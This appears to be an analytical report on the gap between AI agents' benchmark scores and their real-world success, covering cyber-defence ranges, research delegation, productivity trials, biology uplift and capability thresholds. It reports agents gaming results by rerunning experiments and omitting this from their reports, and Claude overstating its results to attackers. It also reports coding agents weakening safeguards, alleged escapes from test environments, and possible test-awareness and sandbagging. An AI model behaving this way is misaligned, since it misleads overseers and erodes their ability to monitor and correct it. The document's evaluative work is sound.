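The abstract of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* states that defenders reduced the attacker's success "to 0–55%". *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, states that they reduced it "by 0–55%". The original wording fits the results better. In the 55% case, the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11, a 45% reduction, and several defenses reduced its success by 100%. Even that wording covers only the stronger defenses. An agent guarding a single machine made little difference on the larger network, and alias2-mini, a smaller model, did not reduce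 the number of machines lost on the enterprise network.

The 55% also overstates the defender's success, because the attacker still achieved its main goal, control of the system that manages the network's accounts. The attacker got back in through the defender's own monitoring tools, which the defender had failed to secure. The attacker succeeded end to end both with and without the defender, though it took about 12 hours with the defender and 4 without.

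On the 30-machine network, the agents achieved a perfect defense by blocking connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The company's staff and customers would presumably have lost access too, but the score counts only the attacker's flags. A real company would need a defense that keeps its services running. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a related warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

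On the military network, the attacker had less time when it faced a defender. Without one, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over all 16 machines, and it captured only 3 of them in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The defended runs lasted about seven hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and less than five with alias2-mini. The researchers ended both runs because the attacker had stopped making progress, but it might have found a way in if it had been given several sessions.

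The alias2-mini defender probably contributed little to its result there. It set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, monitored the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. Strong passwords and other protections already in place kept the attacker out.

Other conditions favored the defenders. On the enterprise and military networks, they had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. The attacker was told to be stealthy but was very noisy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker. A competent human team might still have done better than some of these agents. On the enterprise network, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine after four hours and could do nothing more.

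Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and sells AI-based security systems. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the enterprise and military networks and sells such simulations. The finding that static ranges have become inadequate and need AI defenders serves both companies' commercial interests, although the results also include embarrassing failures by alias2-mini.

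### Detection without containment

These runs show that the retry model has to be applied carefully. On the enterprise network, the Claude Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after about two hours and blocked its address, but the attack continued. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes, but achieved even less. On the military network, the Claude Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for six more hours without success.

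The q in the formula must therefore be the probability that a failure leads to containment, not that it triggers an alert. A defender that detects failures very well but responds poorly would have a q close to zero. The formula does not account for the fact that detection can still slow the attacker down, which could give a human team time to act.

In the later study, Balassone and colleagues ran 20 more attacks against AI defenders, ten on the enterprise network and ten on the military one. They varied the style of the attacker and the model behind the defender. All ten attacks on the enterprise network compromised it, while all ten on the military network failed or ended in a stalemate.

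Half of the attacks succeeded overall, but neither network's success rate was close to that average. If each new attempt had a 50% chance of success, an attacker who kept trying on the military network would be expected to get in soon, but all ten attempts there failed. Successes clustered by network, just as GPT-5's successes clustered by task in METR's tests. An evaluator would have judged AI defenders useless after testing only the enterprise network and nearly perfect after testing only the military one.

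The 20 attacks had no matching runs without defenders, so the results don't show how much the defenders added to the protections each network already had. Each run lasted about six hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcomes, because the attackers on the military network had run out of new approaches and were repeating earlier ones. That may be true of a single run, but in the earlier study, the attacker took over the same network without defenders only after several sessions.

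### Commercial defense tools

The defenders in these studies used open-source security software, which follows its operator's instructions. Many companies use commercial products that also act without instructions. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested two AI agents that adjusted the settings of one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a network of eight machines. One agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other used a small security model from Cisco. After each round of changes, an automated attack tool tested the network again.

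The settings the agents chose accounted for only 1.8% of the recorded blocks with Claude and 0.7% with Cisco's model. The product's automatic system, which the agents did not control, made the rest. The agents' true shares may be higher, because the product reports some repeated blocks only once an hour. However, one of the most common settings, a rule against password theft, reacted mainly to normal system activity rather than to the attack tool. Anyone who simply counted blocks would have credited the agents with the product's work and with false alarms.

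The automatic system's behavior also changed during the study, although nobody had changed its configuration. It restricted accounts' activity 111 times in a test on May 18 and 991 times in a test on May 20, and neither test included settings chosen by an agent. An agent tested on the later date could have looked far more effective for reasons unrelated to its choices.

Prinos and Brush showed that a defender's score can depend on software that a simulation leaves out, so a simulated score could be too low or too high. They did not test the same agents in a simulation, so their study does not measure how much a defender's score drops outside one. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack tool they used, and they tested only one product on one small network.

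In Prinos and Brush's early trials, alerts from previous attacks accumulated until the product treated the machines as high-risk. It then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attack tool so quickly that several tests in a row produced almost no data. They began clearing the alerts between runs so that every test started from the same conditions. A real attacker can't clear the defenders' records before trying again, so a failed attack can make the next one harder.

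## Results from real work and trials with people

In real work, people choose which tasks to give an agent, step in when it goes wrong and discard work they can't use. Unlike benchmark scores, records of this work can show whether an agent is useful, but they are harder to interpret because the tasks and the amount of human help change from month to month.

### Research tasks delegated at OpenAI

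On November 18, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
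|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The average therefore understates their success at the first kind of work and overstates it at the second. The 79% may also overstate how well agents detect problems, because if most training runs have none, an agent that reports nothing will usually be right.

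METR's time horizons would suggest higher success rates, though the two measures are not directly comparable. A model with a 16-hour horizon, about the longest that METR can measure reliably, should complete well over half of three-hour tasks. But METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's request may depend on knowledge that only the team has. The human times are also OpenAI's estimates, and its researchers may be faster on their own code than the professionals METR hires, who are new to each task. Work that takes a researcher three hours could therefore take METR's professionals much longer.

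The success rate rose from 23% to 46%, but the agents did not necessarily become twice as capable. OpenAI cautioned that researchers, who decide what to delegate, may have changed what they assigned. If researchers learned which requests agents handle well, the success rate would rise even without a better model.

The overall success rate can also fall when agents get better at every kind of task. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and 80% of its work is routine. Its overall success rate is 52%. A better agent completes 70% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones, so researchers trust it with more unusual work, which now makes up 60% of the total. The overall rate falls to 46%.

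Users appear to be giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the use of OpenAI's Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Comparing tasks of similar length, as OpenAI did, partly controls for this change, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

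In an earlier report from September 6, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier, not the researchers' own judgments, to determine whether tasks succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the results in either direction. For example, if the classifier labeled 40 of 100 tasks successful, 40 unsuccessful and 20 uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison.

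According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over about six months involved at least one human intervention. The success rate would therefore be more than twice as high if it counted all successes instead of only the unaided ones. The unaided rate may slightly understate the agents' ability, because a researcher may step in to change the request or to speed up an agent that would have succeeded anyway.

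An agent can be valuable even if it fails at most of its tasks, as long as people can spot the failures with little effort. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers reflect how useful researchers believe the agents are, which may differ from how much the agents speed up the work. OpenAI's activity records don't isolate the agents' effect either. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown.

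### Whole research projects

A task of a few hours is usually one part of a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could carry out the whole project. They chose two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question, six days, web access, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

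The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed approaches much like those of the original authors, but they tested these on small datasets, some of them made up, and presented the resulting lack of evidence as a finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished early, with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

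The agents had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never accepted either paper in dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of changing the research. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in multi-agent systems, which often had evidence of an error but did not act on it. The model might have scored well on a component test of reviewing papers, but in these projects that skill did not lead the agents to recover from their errors.

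Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. A poor harness does not seem to explain the failures, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw nearly all the same problems.

Other groups have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. This avoids prejudice against AI, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one of 20 gets in is 88%. This is the system's pass@20, but readers may take the announcement as evidence of what it usually produces. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same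 papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Some developers disclose their failures. The team behind the AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, submitted three of its papers to a workshop and reported that one scored above the acceptance threshold. OpenAI likewise describes its published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists as curated illustrations, not a systematic sample. Such examples can show that a model is capable of a result, but they don't give a success rate.

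*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a numerical measure of success. Agents had to invent an AI training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips but had no internet access.

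On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The method also made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. The useful part seemed to come from earlier methods that the model already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were, so an evaluator who relied on them would have overestimated both agents' success. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as a way "to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its report.

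Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they had less to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

Comparing agents with a published method sets a high standard because researchers publish the ideas that work. A typical human team with the same budget might also have failed to match SDPO. The agents could not reproduce this one successful innovation, but the test covers only one research problem and does not measure how they compare with an average researcher.

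### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with that of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, by the standard of a client deciding whether to accept it.

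The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are higher:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the benchmark's release | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The newer models also had better harnesses, which may explain part of the increase. The best model still failed on more than five-sixths of the projects.

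The automation rate is a strict measure. It does not count a building plan that a client would accept after one round of corrections, or an agent's draft that lets a freelancer finish the job in half the time. The rate can therefore understate how much of the work agents can do, but it is a better guide than a step score for a client deciding whether to replace a freelancer with an agent.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that all six models tested fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks.

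### Developers who worked faster or slower

A success rate does not measure whether an agent saves time. METR tested for time savings directly in its 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

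Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Users' survey answers can therefore be wrong about even the direction of an effect.

The result seems to conflict with the benchmark scores of the time, but a model can complete many tasks and still cost its users time. Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to explain a task to an agent and 15 to check the result. If the agent fails, the developer does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of p and a task that takes T minutes by hand, the expected time is

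20 + (1 − p)T.

The agent saves time only if pT is greater than 20. The developer's own speed therefore matters as much as the agent's success rate:

| Agent's success rate | Task that takes 60 minutes by hand | Task that takes 30 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 26 minutes |

A developer who knows the code well might do in 30 minutes what would take a newcomer an hour. At a 50% success rate, the agent would save the newcomer time and slow down the expert. This may partly explain METR's result, since the developers in its study had worked on their projects for years.

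The relevant p is the share of results that the developer can use. In METR's study of SWE-bench, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, so a benchmark score can overstate p. The formula can also be too pessimistic, because a failed attempt may contain useful code and the developer can do something else while the agent works.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

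Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers were by then declining to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. It could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once.

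Developers could also distort the result by choosing which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid having to do any of them without AI. The trial will then find no benefit, although AI cuts the developer's total working time by 25%.

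METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November 30, avoids this problem by giving all participants an AI model and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

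Everyone in the pilot worked with AI, so the pilot measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one. The task also has a clear numerical goal, which suits current agents well. Even on this task, a 1.8-fold speed-up could correspond to a small difference in results. If most of the improvement comes in the first few hours, the group with a slightly better model can reach the other group's final result much earlier.

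Time saved on single tasks may not carry over to a whole project. If programming takes up 40% of a project and AI halves that time, the project takes 20% less time. OpenAI says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit the overall pace.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. An agent might take ten minutes to make a chart that would have taken an analyst five hours, but if the analyst would never have made it by hand, the agent has not saved five hours. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. Speed was how much less time a task took, and value was what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

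### Novices in the laboratory

Developers of AI models also worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Most tests of this risk use written questions, on which models do well. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to fit their own specialties.

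Novices can get much of this benefit on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

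The results were very different when people had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for up to 39 sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks ranged from basic handling of liquids to cell culture and virus production. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

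| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In the first row, four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

AI may have helped modestly on individual tasks. The group with AI had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a statistical model that combined all five estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

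The gap between the written and practical results has several likely causes. A written question already describes the problem and includes the details needed to solve it, whereas a novice in a laboratory must first notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately to the model. The novice must then carry out the advice, which takes manual skill that a correct answer does not provide.

A determined attacker might achieve more than the trial's participants did, because they might have more than eight weeks, some training or skilled partners. The attacker might also achieve less, because the participants received a working laboratory and instruction in using AI models, while an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention.

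The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. RAND's 2025 trial of novices on security puzzles became outdated within months, when agents learned to solve the puzzles themselves. That precedent applies only partly to laboratory work, because someone still has to do the physical tasks. Only a new trial can show whether better advice now makes a larger difference.

### Reported intrusions

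*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

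An agent can do 90% of the work and still have little or no chance of succeeding alone. If the attack would have failed without the human decisions, the agent's unaided success rate is zero, however little time those decisions took. But if the operators only approved steps the agent would have taken anyway, it might have done almost as well without them. Anthropic's figures don't show which was the case.

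Claude also overstated its results to the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Epoch AI found the same problem in the agents' research reports.

Unlike AISI's ranges, these were real networks whose owners might have been monitoring them. The case therefore shows that an agent can do most of the work of a successful intrusion under real conditions. It gives only a rough idea of how often such attacks succeed, because it covers one group using one model, and the results also reflect whatever skill the operators had.

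Agents have also caused security incidents at the companies that build them. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. EconoTimes reports that two internal coding agents later weakened safeguards meant to detect problematic AI behavior. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes from testing environments.

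Nobody can calculate a success rate from such reports. A developer sees attacks that use its own service, but not those that use an open-weight model on the attacker's computers, and it is more likely to notice a clumsy attacker than a careful one. The number of known cases is therefore too low. But a successful attack attracts more attention than hundreds of failed attempts, so the known cases can make agents look more reliable than they are.

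Incidents can also reveal behavior that is too rare for a test to catch. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 100,000, a test of 500 runs has a 99.5% chance of missing it. A company that runs the same agent a million times should expect about ten cases.

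## What the gap means for dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers have to choose safeguards before a model has a record in real use. Many rely on capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. METR lists twelve developers with such policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that these policies have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

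A threshold usually describes a real-world outcome, such as a novice making a known biological weapon with a model's help. No developer can test that directly, so they all infer the ability from substitute tests, which range from written questions to attacks on real software in a laboratory.

### What counts as evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk and needs safeguards even during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards, it must halt further development.

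In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-secured targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical threshold if, without human guidance, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-secured real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-secured targets when given only the goal.

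OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. "Deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, can follow. An internal safety group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone is not conclusive. In practice, though, a low score can be enough for the group to conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action.

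Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. "Early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to that level. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. After an alert, it may add protections, or revise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the level.

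Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) does not specify tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It now explains its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

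Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the higher one.

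Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code sets no common pass marks; each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin and justifies which risks it accepts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so the same tests probably supply much of the evidence for both documents.

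### Biology: a judgment from written questions

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one judgment rests mainly on component tests and another partly on end-to-end tests. The first concerns biology, where OpenAI treats Astra as High capability. OpenAI suspects that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Expert testing and earlier laboratory studies inform the assessment, but OpenAI explains its conclusion with scores on four sets of questions.

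| Subject of the questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Experts' own unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI derived the thresholds from experts' scores. Astra passed three of the four, but it passed the third only after an adjustment. For that threshold, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted as correct another 16 that Astra had refused or answered incompletely for safety reasons. The adjusted score is an upper bound, since Astra might have answered some of those 16 wrongly. Excluding them would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra would still have passed.

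OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says further laboratory studies could change it. The scores do not show that a novice with Astra could make a weapon. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices gained no significant advantage from using AI models, even though models of that generation already outscored virologists on written tests. Two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

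OpenAI also used component tests to conclude that Astra is not Critical in biology. Astra fell below the indicative threshold on all four tests of biological prediction. On one, which involved predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set. It based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts.

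Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how a component score can mislead. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". In the other test, a second AI model graded the answers using its own predictions, so a high score could mean that Astra had learned to reproduce that model's mistakes.

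### Cybersecurity: a judgment from working exploits

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity, based partly on benchmark results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the agent turns known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of flaws from its training data inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and that it used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

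OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their test copy lacked some of the real product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. If OpenAI had stopped at the first result, the unrealistic test environment would have made Astra's success look more significant than it was. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

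These tests closely match the wording of the threshold, because Astra had to go from a goal to a working exploit. They do not cover a whole attack on an organization, and nobody was defending the systems. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but these experiments covered two, so the wider claim depends partly on the benchmarks and on OpenAI's judgment.

The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet and faced different targets. An evaluator with only these results might have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

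### Why success and failure carry different weight

A single end-to-end success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure proves much less because the next attempt might succeed. On component tests, a low score is often more informative than a high one. If the model lacks an ability that a harm requires, it cannot cause that harm on its own, whatever its other scores.

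| Result | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|
| High component score | It may have one of the abilities that the harm requires |
| Low component score | It probably can't cause the harm alone, if the harm requires this ability and the test measured it fully |
| End-to-end success | It can do the task under the test's conditions |
| End-to-end failure | It probably can't do the task reliably under the test's conditions |

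A high score on one component of a task does not establish that the model has the other abilities the task requires, can combine them, and can recover from mistakes. Astra's answers about virus experiments do not show whether a novice could use them in a laboratory.

A model with a low end-to-end score might do better under conditions that favor an attacker. The attacker might make more attempts than the evaluator, use a better harness or choose a target without defenders. A person could also take over where the agent gets stuck. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an agent completes each of four stages 90% of the time but the other only 5% of the time. The agent alone succeeds in about 3% of attacks. If a skilled person handles the difficult stage and always succeeds, the success rate rises to about 66%.

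*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes a similar objection to the High threshold for cybersecurity. The definition requires automation, but AI could greatly help human attackers before it can automate their work. A test of agents working alone would miss that danger.

A low component score is weaker evidence that a model falls below a dangerous-capability threshold if a person or another tool can supply the missing ability. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes helping an expert develop a new threat. An expert might already have some of the skills that OpenAI's tests measure, and specialized software might supply others.

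### Ten failures and a hundred attempts

Suppose an agent fails all ten independent runs of a test. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. After n failures and no successes, this bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

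Even a much lower success rate can be dangerous if the agent can make many attempts. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The table combines the two calculations.

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
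| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

An evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardened network cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 5,800 runs nearly $1 million. A large developer could afford this for a few simulated networks, but it could not run thousands of laboratory trials with people.

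The system card also includes results from small samples. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's set. If the seven were a random sample of such challenges, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of them.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real results often cluster by target, as they did in the attacks on networks with AI defenders. The 26% bound therefore applies only to targets like the one tested.

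For an attacker, a 1% success rate could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance, or that attempts always succeed against one target in a hundred and always fail against the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts on a single randomly chosen target have a 1% chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen targets still has a 63% chance. If each failure has a 10% chance of leading defenders to end the attack, the 63% falls to about 9%.

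### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to draw out a model's full ability, for example by improving the harness, the instructions or the computing budget. If they do too little of it, a dangerous model can look safe, and more runs of the same test cannot correct the error.

OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could get from the model. It tests versions that almost never refuse on safety grounds, with the highest settings and the best available harness. If it plans to release a model's weights, the tests should include further training, because attackers could also train the model further. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better method.

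Developers do not always meet this standard. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a large underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps. Its first policy also specified how much computing power to use for elicitation, but Anthropic removed that figure in 2024 because specific methods can quickly go out of date.

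Removing a model's refusals does not always raise its score. A version of Astra without refusals scored higher than the version with them on one Critical biology test (0.45 versus 0.42) and lower on another (0.35 versus 0.40). OpenAI reported results for both versions, which is safer than assuming the one without refusals is stronger.

Elicitation can also overstate a risk. An agent with 64 assistants, a large budget and tools chosen by security experts resembles a well-funded attacker, not a novice. A fair test of a threshold about novices would give the model the resources a novice could obtain, including freely available harnesses.

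Models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges in its own assessment. They may also covertly underperform, which would make any score too low.

Developers can use their own progress as evidence in AI research, but they lack such evidence in other fields. Google DeepMind can do this because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. Anthropic likewise ties part of its threshold to results. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

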